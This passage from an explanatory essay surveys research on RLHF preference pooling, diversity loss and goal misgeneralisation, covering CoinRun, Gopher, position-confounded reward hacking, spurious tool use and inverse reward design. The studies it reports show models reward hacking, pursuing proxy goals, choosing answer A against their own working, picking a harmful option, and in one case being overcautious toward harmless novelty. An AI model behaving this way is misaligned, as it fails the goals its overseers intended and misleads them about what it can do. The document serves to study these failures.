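With more than two answers, the pooled score is not a simple majority vote either. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it ranks answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule under which an answer's standing is its average share of the vote against all the others. This assumes unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs. Suppose 60 per cent of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A:

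| Answer | Share against the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% |

B gets the highest score, although most raters prefer A to B. Without C, A would have won. The preferences the model learns can therefore depend on which weak answers the developer happened to include.

The raters who prefer A could also make A win by pretending to like B least. B's average would then fall to 40 per cent, below A's 60. Siththaranjan and colleagues note this incentive to misreport, a known weakness of Borda count.

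### Sixteen summaries of the same post

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) measured how much variety a model loses. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts. They trained one version only on example summaries, a stage called *supervised fine-tuning*. After that stage, they trained another version further with RLHF, using a reward model trained on about 64,000 human comparisons and setting β to 0.05. Each version wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts.

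The researchers scored the variety within each set of 16 summaries in three ways. They counted distinct word sequences, compared meanings using a program that represents each text as a list of numbers, and checked whether summaries contradicted or implied one another. After RLHF, variety was much lower on the first two measures but showed no meaningful difference on the third.

The third result suggests that RLHF mostly removed variation in wording and emphasis. If it had mainly removed inaccurate summaries, the remaining ones should have contradicted each other less, and they did not, though an automatic test for contradictions is a crude way to check this.

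Summaries of different posts also became somewhat more alike. Using the same reward model to choose the best of 16 summaries from the first version did not reduce diversity on the first two measures. Some of the lost diversity must therefore come from how RLHF uses the reward model's scores.

Kirk and colleagues also tested models trained to follow general instructions and found no meaningful differences in variety. They suspect their measures suit short texts better than long ones.

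Their most awkward result is that heavier penalties produced less varied summaries, and generally worse ones, when they tried values of β from 0.01 to 1. According to the 60/40 calculation, a heavier penalty should preserve more variety. They do not explain the discrepancy. The calculation describes the best possible model under the objective, and real training may stop far from it. The calculation therefore shows what the objective rewards, but raising β can't be relied on to preserve variety in practice.

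### Time is a river

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, took 100 open-ended requests that real users had sent to a chatbot and put each one to more than 70 models, 50 times per model. They measured how similar the answers were on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. In the best-known example, 25 models wrote metaphors about time, and the answers appeared to form two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

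Jiang and colleagues also collected 31,250 human judgments, with 25 people rating each item. Reward models' scores correlated less strongly with the average human rating when answers were of similar quality or when raters disagreed. Jiang and colleagues take this to mean that reward models give different scores to answers that people like equally. Some of this drop was inevitable, though, because correlations fall when items differ less in quality, and the average rating is noisier when raters disagree.

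The larger claim has not held up so well. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the metaphor test with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Some of the 750 answers offered several metaphors. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of them and a weaver in 13.6 per cent, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. In 2,150 answers from the original study, a river appeared in 90.2 per cent and weaving in 3.3 per cent. So there was one dominant idea and many rare ones, rather than two groups. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

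Schaeffer and colleagues mainly object to the standard of comparison. Answers to unrelated requests have a similarity of about 0.11, which makes 0.8 look extreme, but Jiang and colleagues call this a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as a river and a thief. These pairs typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of them were above 0.8. Pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains.

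Neither study has a human baseline. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a model that does the same may be reproducing human habits faithfully. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect answers from people through a crowdsourcing site but suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

Tests where no answer is better than another avoid this problem. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models to choose evenly among several options, and more than 94 per cent of calls gave the same one. People are also poor at choosing randomly, but few would favour one option so heavily. For some prompts, the gap in the model's internal scores was more than 14, or odds of over a million to one. Doubling the temperature, the setting that makes output more random, would halve the gap to 7, but the odds would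 still be about 1,100 to one. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), whose tests included Claude-4.6, Gemini-3.1 and Qwen-3.6, found that most models favoured the option labelled C regardless of its content.

### Familiar text, and other stages of training

The 60/40 calculation assumes that raters judge answers on their merits. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues found that raters also tend to prefer text to which the original model gives a high probability, even when the answers are equally correct. Collecting more ratings doesn't remove this *typicality bias*, because raters share it.

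The bias makes common answers more common. Suppose raters see no difference in quality, but familiarity adds α times the logarithm of an answer's original probability to its score. The best policy under the objective then raises each original probability to the power 1 + α/β and rescales the results to sum to 1. If α and β are both 0.1 (the value for α is invented), the model squares its original probabilities. If it originally gave one answer 80 per cent of the time and an alternative 20 per cent, the odds become 0.64 to 0.04, so the alternative falls to about 6 per cent even though raters thought it was just as good.

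Ratings may not be the main cause of lost variety in every model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites research in which some model families lost most variety during supervised fine-tuning and others during *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It also reports that some models' output is more varied than the text it is meant to match. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites one study in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* found that the two kinds of training affect different kinds of variety: how widely a model spreads probability across possible next words, and how much its finished answers differ.

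*When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) reports that prolonged supervised fine-tuning on worked examples alone cut a measure of the model's uncertainty about its next word from 0.184 to 0.024. The model's accuracy on first attempts at a set of maths problems rose slightly, from 15.2 to 15.8 per cent, but its chance of getting at least one right answer in several attempts fell from 30.5 to 27.0 per cent.

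A model's repetitive choices can also come from its training text rather than from raters' preferences. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's tendency to write stories about a man called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in the data used after its initial training.

### Variety that people want removed

If 60 per cent of raters say that the capital of Australia is Canberra and 40 per cent say Sydney, a model that answers Canberra 98 per cent of the time is more accurate than its raters. Amplifying the majority answer in this way removes common mistakes as well as minority tastes, and much of what RLHF removes is wrong, rude or dangerous. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a practical handbook, warns that too much variety makes responses random and unhelpful.

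RLHF also makes models better at their tasks. Kirk and colleagues used GPT-4 in place of human judges to compare models on summarizing and following instructions. For both tasks, it rated the RLHF models higher than those with only supervised fine-tuning. The advantage held on unfamiliar inputs, and the RLHF models lost much less quality than the others on instructions with several steps. Kirk and colleagues suggest supervised fine-tuning where variety matters, such as for writing stories, and RLHF for chatbots that must handle unexpected requests.

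Developers also have reason to override some users. A person asking for help with a crime may well prefer the answer that helps, but treating that preference as a matter of taste would make the product worse for everyone else.

### Scoring answers with a range

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that outputs a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. One version of their method, *distributional preference learning*, gives each answer a mean and a variance, and the other gives a probability to each of several fixed score levels. Both learn from ordinary comparisons, with no information about who made them. If raters disagree about an answer in a way that a single score can't fit, the model gives that answer a wider range.

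The researchers tested the method on ratings published by Anthropic. Half the comparisons recorded which answer was more helpful and honest, and half recorded which was less harmful, but the reward model's input did not identify which criterion applied. In the mean-and-variance version of the method, the text of the answers explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness ratings alone and 77 per cent for the harmlessness ratings alone. When the two sets were combined, the figure fell to 53 per cent, correctly indicating that an unrecorded factor was causing the ratings to differ.

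They then used *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. The last two rows of the table come from the version with fixed score levels. The cautious rule judges each answer by the bottom 1 per cent of its range.

| Ratings used | Score used | Prefers harmful answer | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
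|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Single | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | Single | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | Single | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both | Average of range | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both | Cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The range helped only when the researchers used the cautious rule. Judged by its average, the new model preferred harmful answers more often than the ordinary one. In the mean-and-variance version, the cautious rule reduced that rate from 30.5 to 20.3 per cent. These figures describe how reward models score existing answers, and the researchers did not report how a chatbot trained on those scores would behave.

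Caution suits this case because the raters who marked an answer down were often objecting to harm. When raters disagree over taste, the same rule favours whatever nobody dislikes, which tends to produce bland writing. A cautious chatbot would also leave out the Pell Grant information, because with the invented values it is worth 20 to some users but −1 to most, and the rule goes by the lowest value.

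### More varied answers, or the right one for the user

Other methods try to restore variety directly. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds a reward for novelty during training. Variety was 16.66 per cent higher than with ordinary RLHF on Google's Gemma-2B model and 6.22 per cent higher on the larger Gemma-7B. The researchers judged the balance between variety and quality to be favourable.

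Users can get some of the effect without retraining. In *verbalized sampling*, the user asks for several answers with a probability for each, and picks one at random according to those probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that this did about as well as asking for all the answers, and sometimes worse. In one comparison, GPT-4o covered 92.8 per cent of the possible answers when asked for up to 100, and 87.2 per cent when asked for probabilities too.

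When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid what most language models would say, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48 per cent to about 35. But the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise, and many more answers became impossible to classify. The researchers did not check whether the metaphors were any good.

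More variety would not by itself help a person who wants one particular kind of answer. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026), a system trained by reinforcement learning was supposed to ask users about their preferences before helping with a medical question. It asked a violin maker, a doctor, a teacher and five others the same three questions in the same order, although all eight wanted different things. The system was a baseline for the paper's own method, so its designers had little incentive to make it work well. Still, it shows that a model given the chance to ask questions won't necessarily learn anything useful about the person.

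Even a model that asked good questions would need someone to decide which preferences it should follow. Users can reasonably choose how long an answer should be, but developers won't let them choose whether to receive instructions for making a weapon. Political questions, medical advice and jokes that offend some people fall between these cases, and developers could defensibly let each user decide or apply one standard to everybody. Developers can't tell from the ratings which choices to leave to users, because the ratings only record what people preferred.

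Plank recommends that researchers publish each person's ratings instead of the majority label, along with background information about the raters where they can do so responsibly. Outsiders could then check whose preferences differed from the pooled score. In the admissions example, a range of scores could show that raters disagree about answers on the Pell Grant, but nobody could connect the disagreement to income unless the developer had recorded the raters' incomes.

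## Goal misgeneralisation: learning a detail that never varied in training

Even a correct reward can leave the goal ambiguous, much as pooled ratings show which answer people chose but not why. If a detail never varies during training, the reward can't show whether it matters, and the agent may learn to treat it as part of the goal. This extra requirement comes from the training data, not from the objective the designer specified.

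### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game for testing whether agents can handle levels they have never seen. The character starts at the far left and must get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so they vary widely, but the coin is always at the far right.

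Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 game levels with the coin always at the end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents' skills carried over to the new levels, where they still avoided the obstacles, but they pursued the wrong goal, generally ignoring the coin and running on to the end of the level.

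An agent that runs through a level will hit some coins by accident, so the researchers also worked out how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would touch it. The trained agents missed the coin less often than such an agent would, so the coin may have had some influence on them.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) give exact rates for their own version of the experiment, which they scored differently. On 50,000 test levels, a trained agent got the coin 59.13 per cent of the time, compared with 55.50 per cent for a crude program that only moved or jumped to the right. The trained agent's small advantage could come entirely from avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. In one level, the agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall while the coin lay behind it. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and made the coin invisible, their agent earned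 almost the same reward as before.

Langosco and colleagues found that agents pursued the coin much more reliably when just 2 per cent of the training levels had it in a random place, and raising that share helped further. When Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position within the last fifth of each training level, their agent learned to find coins anywhere.

Another of Langosco and colleagues' agents was harder to correct. It controlled a mouse looking for cheese in a maze, and in training the cheese was always in the top right corner. When the researchers let the cheese appear in a larger and larger region around that corner, the agent improved, but it kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

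### Why the reward could not settle the matter

Call the reward for getting the coin R, and an imaginary reward for reaching the end of the level R′. If the coin is always at the end, then for every attempt in training

R(attempt) = R′(attempt)

Reinforcement learning adjusts the agent using only these numbers. If another designer had wanted an agent that ran to the end and had used R′, with the same levels, initial network and random choices, she would have ended up with exactly the same agent. Training longer on those levels would not help, because every further attempt would also earn the same under both rewards.

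Moving the coin in a few levels breaks the tie, but only just. Suppose an agent that seeks the coin always gets it, while one that runs to the end gets a moved coin by accident 55.5 per cent of the time, like Armstrong and colleagues' crude program. In Langosco and colleagues' version the coin is worth 10 points. If the coin has moved in 2 per cent of levels, the runner's average loss per level is

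0.02 × 0.445 × 10 ≈ 0.09 points

The loss is less than 1 per cent of the available reward, so a designer who looked only at average training scores could easily miss it. But it is concentrated in the levels where the two goals differ, and the agent encounters those levels many times over 200 million training steps.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls the original situation *goal-environment ambiguity* and gives a general result that training under it may lead to goal misgeneralisation. Whether it does depends on the *inductive bias* of the network and the training method, which is their tendency to learn some patterns more readily than others. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a substitute goal when it is simpler than the real one or gives more frequent signs of progress.

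Such tendencies are hard to predict in detail. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89 per cent of the time, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way, so colour mattered more than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) also trained agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, but their agents generally favoured shape over colour.

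### "What's 6?"

Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, ten worked examples of a computer evaluating expressions such as −3 − f + q. In each example, the computer asked the user for the value of each unknown and then gave the answer. Every example had exactly two unknowns, and Gopher mishandled a harmless variation, a sum with no unknowns.

When an expression had one or three unknowns, Gopher generally asked the right number of questions, but when it had none, Gopher still asked a question. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?", and after the user replied that 6 was 6, it answered 8. Its instructions said that there might be no unknowns and the computer should give the answer once it knew all the values.

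Gopher behaved as if the goal was to ask at least one question and then answer. The examples fitted that goal as well as the intended one, because none of them included an expression that was complete from the start. Gopher had not learned to ask exactly two questions, so it picked up only part of the detail that was fixed in the examples. The mistake led to one pointless exchange with the user.

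The detail that never varies can be harder to notice than the number of unknowns. In another experiment, Shah and colleagues built a gridworld in which an agent earns points for apples, loses points when monsters catch it, and can pick up shields that destroy monsters. They trained the agent in 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present. In 200-step episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields it no longer needed, and got fewer apples. Agents trained in 100-step episodes had experienced a world without monsters and did not make this mistake.

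### The same failures in newer language models

Researchers have since produced failures very similar to both of these in newer language models, though the models were small and freely available rather than the leading commercial systems.

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned 1,266 school maths problems into multiple-choice questions and trained models on them by reinforcement learning. In one version of the training set, the correct answer was always option A. The rewards were all correct, but a model could earn them either by solving the problems or by always choosing A. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the options in random order.

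| Model | Accuracy, shuffled training | Accuracy, "always A" training | Chose A after "always A" training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 67% | 26% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 82% | 31% | 94% |

The larger Qwen2.5 models kept most of their accuracy. Size can't be the whole explanation, since the Llama model has 8 billion parameters and still failed. The first stage of training may have made the models more likely than usual to learn the shortcut, because they had to give a letter without writing out any working.

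Some models worked out the right number but chose A anyway. A program that compared the number in the working with the correct answer found this in about 29 per cent of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's test answers. A language model acting as judge found it in 43 per cent. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the two methods gave 19 and 66 per cent. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but both methods show a large increase over shuffled training.

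The preference for A also spread to other subjects. On 50 general-knowledge questions, the smaller Qwen model chose A 77 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent after training with shuffled options. On a question that offered a harmful option and an honest one, it chose the harmful option 84 per cent of the time when that was A and never when it was B. This was a single question, asked 50 times in each order, so it shows that the preference can affect such choices but not how often it would. Further training with shuffled options did not fully undo the effect. In two of three runs, the model still chose A for about 84 per cent of the general-knowledge questions.

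The closest counterpart to Gopher's question is a needless web search. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 500 factual questions, for which searching the web helps, and 500 maths problems, for which it doesn't. In one run, every factual question began with a meaningless label that looked like a reference to a web index. When the researchers then put the same label on school maths problems, the model searched the web in 40.1 per cent of them, compared with 0.9 per cent without the label.

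The model did not pick up every such association. When the researchers put labels that suggested programming on the maths problems in training, the model did not learn to run code whenever it saw those labels. It had made little progress on the maths problems, whereas its accuracy on the factual questions rose from about 45 to 75 per cent. Yang and colleagues suggest that a cue can trigger tool use only after a model has learned to use the tool well. Programming labels on the factual questions had little effect either, so the meaning of the label seems to matter too.

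Yang and colleagues also varied the share of questions with the cue that were factual. The cue this time was an instruction about the format of the answer. When 80 per cent of these questions were factual, the cue still raised needless searching by 8 to 12 percentage points. At 70 per cent the effect disappeared. The model thus needed far more exceptions than the CoinRun agent, for which 2 per cent made a large difference. This is probably because an agent that ran past the coin lost the reward, whereas a model that searched needlessly and then solved the problem lost no reward. One could therefore also call this an omission, since the reward didn't discourage pointless searches, which nobody wanted. They ran each version of the training only once, so the threshold may not be exact.

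To fix this, they had another language model judge every use of a tool, and they subtracted half a point for each unnecessary one. Needless searches fell almost to zero, and accuracy on the maths problems did not drop. But the judge's instructions classed double-checking as unnecessary, so the new reward could itself penalise a harmless precaution. The published results for this fix cover maths problems, where a search is never needed, so they don't show whether the model also made fewer useful searches.

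### Goals or habits

Some of these systems may not have anything worth calling a goal. The CoinRun agent might be trying to reach the end of the level, or it might just have a habit of moving right. This distinction matters little under Shah and colleagues' minimal definition of a goal, which is based only on behaviour. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses a stricter concept, *internally represented goals*. These need not be explicit, but they must play a role similar to that of a learned reward the agent uses to plan.

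As agents improve, a better understanding of the world will help those that plan towards a wrong goal to reach it, but it may not help those that act from habit, and a habit may stop working when conditions change.

Langosco and colleagues tested the CoinRun agent by making the wall at the end of the level permeable. An agent that aimed for the wall should have stopped there. In all 114 cases where it reached the wall, the agent went through and kept moving right. Yet its *critic*, the part that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall. The critic and the part that chooses actions had learned different things, so it is hard to attribute a single goal to the agent. Moving right regardless of what is there looks more like a habit than a goal, although the agent also had to time its jumps and avoid monsters in levels it had never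 seen.

The researchers also tried a formal test, which compares how well two kinds of explanation predict an agent's path. The first assumes that the agent is heading for some square on a grid, and the second that it has a fixed set of reactions to what is directly in front of it. The first explanation had a probability of 0.9999 for paths that led reliably to a goal's old position, but only 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route. The researchers had constructed these paths by hand, and the test quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds. Its result also depends on which habits it allows for. For example, an agent needs to see more than the next square to follow the habit "keep going right and jump over obstacles".

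Brown and Young tested whether agents' preferences were consistent. They trained 108 agents, each to find either one object or two in succession, and then recorded which object each agent reached first in mazes containing two. If an agent has stable preferences, one score per object should predict its choices. For example, if it picks a cross over a ring with odds of 3 to 1, and the ring over a diamond with odds of 2 to 1, it should pick the cross over the diamond with odds of 6 to 1. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted through the second.

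These agents behaved consistently in new situations, but that doesn't show they were pursuing a goal, because a habit of approaching whatever looks most like a cross would also produce consistent choices. A better test would block the usual route to the suspected goal, or offer a quicker one that the agent had never needed in training. If the agent changed its behaviour and still reached the goal, it would be hard to describe it as following a habit.

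Scoring an agent on the suspected substitute goal as well as the real one makes it easier to tell whether the agent is pursuing the wrong goal or is merely incompetent. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) does this without ever using the substitute in training. One of its games, which Langosco and colleagues also used, rewards agents for opening chests with keys. No test level has more than three chests within reach, so an agent carrying more than three keys is probably collecting them for their own sake. High scores on the substitute and low scores on the real goal show that the agent is still competent.

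### Treating the written reward as evidence

An agent could avoid some of these mistakes by accounting for the uncertainty its training left about the goal. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat the reward its designer wrote as evidence about what she wants, rather than as the definition of it. This evidence is reliable only for the situations she had in mind when she wrote the reward.

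In one example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target, staying on dirt paths and off the grass where possible. She does not think of lava, so her reward doesn't penalise it. An agent that takes the reward literally will drive across lava if that route is shorter.

Suppose that each kind of ground has a weight, and that a route's reward is the sum of the weights of the squares it crosses. Let v be the weights Alice wrote down and w the weights she intends. The method assumes, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) restates it, that designers tend to choose a written reward that leads to truly good behaviour in the training environment. In symbols,

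P(v | w) ∝ exp(β · w·φ(v))

Here φ(v) lists how many squares of each kind the robot would cross, on average, if it followed v in the training world. The product w·φ(v) is how good that behaviour would be by Alice's real standard, and β sets how skilled a designer the robot takes her to be. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible intention:

P(w | v) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w·φ(v)) / Z(w)

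P(w) is what the robot believed beforehand, and Z(w) sums the same exponential over all the rewards that Alice could have written.

The training world has no lava, so the lava entry in φ(v) is zero for every v. The weight Alice intends for lava is multiplied by zero in both the exponential and Z(w), so it affects neither. If the robot's initial beliefs about the different kinds of ground are independent, it learns about dirt and grass from Alice's reward, but its belief about lava doesn't change, even if she wrote a zero for lava.

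### Lava, and ground that only looks suspicious

The robot still has to decide how to act under this uncertainty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each dirt square is worth −1 point, and that the robot assigns equal probability to a lava square being worth −10, 0 or +10. The straight route crosses four dirt squares and one lava square, and a detour crosses eight dirt squares.

| Value of the lava square | Straight route | Detour |
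|---|---|---|
| −10 | −14 | −8 |
| 0 | −4 | −8 |
| +10 | +6 | −8 |
| Average | −4 | −8 |
| Worst case | −14 | −8 |

If the robot goes by the average, it drives into the lava, just as if it had taken Alice's zero literally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have it choose the route with the best worst case:

best route = the one that maximises (lowest w·φ(route) over all plausible w)

The robot takes the detour.

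In tests on small maps where lava covered 5 per cent of the squares, the robot reliably avoided the lava when it had a separate indicator for each kind of ground. In a harder test, it had only 50 raw measurements per square and no indicator for lava. The method still helped, but it helped less when a program first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because that program could mistake lava for the target.

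Suppose instead that the unfamiliar square is a wooden bridge, which is safe and has a true value of 0. Alice's training world had no bridges either, so the robot has the same beliefs and makes the same calculation as it did for lava. It again takes the detour, which is now 4 points worse than the straight route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and give the example of a robot that avoids a giant pot of gold because it has never seen one. The robot's caution leads it to falsely reject something harmless because it is new, much as a starting-state penalty treats a harmless change as damage.

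A less cautious robot would cross the bridge, but it would cross the lava too. To do better, the robot needs information that its training didn't provide, and the obvious way to get it is to ask Alice. If the square is safe with probability p, asking saves the robot at least 4p points on average, because it can take the straight route whenever she says yes. If a question takes up 1 point's worth of her time, it is worth asking when p is more than a quarter. Asking is even more worthwhile if her answer also applies to every other bridge the robot will meet.

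The method also can't find the right reward if nothing on the robot's list of possible rewards is close to it, and the experiments assume that rewards are weighted sums. Worst-case planning needs a reference point for comparing rewards. In these tests, the reference point that worked best was the behaviour expected in training, which further biases the robot towards what is familiar from training.

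### Varied training or a question

Armstrong and colleagues applied a similar idea to CoinRun. Their agent explored 50 levels with the coin in new places, without receiving any reward there, and produced two candidates for what it had been rewarded for in training: reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. A cautious version tried to do both. Another version showed a person two pictures, one for each candidate, so the person could choose the correct one.

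| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Program that only moves right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.13% |
| Cautious agent, no answer from a person | 65.42% |
| Agent given one answer | 71.70% |

One answer from a person therefore improved on the cautious approach by about 6 points, but even the best agent missed more than a quarter of the coins. The method is proprietary to the company Aligned AI, so the result is hard to check. The person's answer was also useful only because one of the agent's two guesses was right.

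Varying the training is simpler when the designer knows which detail to vary. Moving some of the coins takes little effort, and the finished agent doesn't have to interrupt anybody. But variety in general is not enough, since the original CoinRun agents misgeneralised even after seeing 100,000 different levels. The training has to vary the one feature that separates the intended goal from its substitute, and the designer may not think of it. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that was trained before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange a woman's meetings with friends, but learned to book restaurants. Its developers could hardly have known to include a pandemic in its training. Although minimax regret can't supply cases that nobody included, it can help when the relevant cases are present but rare, because it aims to reduce an agent's worst shortfall from the best possible reward rather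 than its average one.

A person can help a system handle an unfamiliar case after training, provided that the system detects that the case is unfamiliar. Shah and colleagues suggest keeping several models that all fit the training data and consulting a person when their outputs differ. They warn that this may be too conservative if the system acts only when all the outputs match, since with enough models, some outputs will differ on almost anything new. Developers could, however, add these cases to the next round of training so that the system doesn't need to consult a person about them again.

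Gopher learned from ten examples to ask for missing information, but every example was a problem with something missing. Developers who want a model to ask useful questions also need to include problems where nothing is missing and the model shouldn't ask anything.
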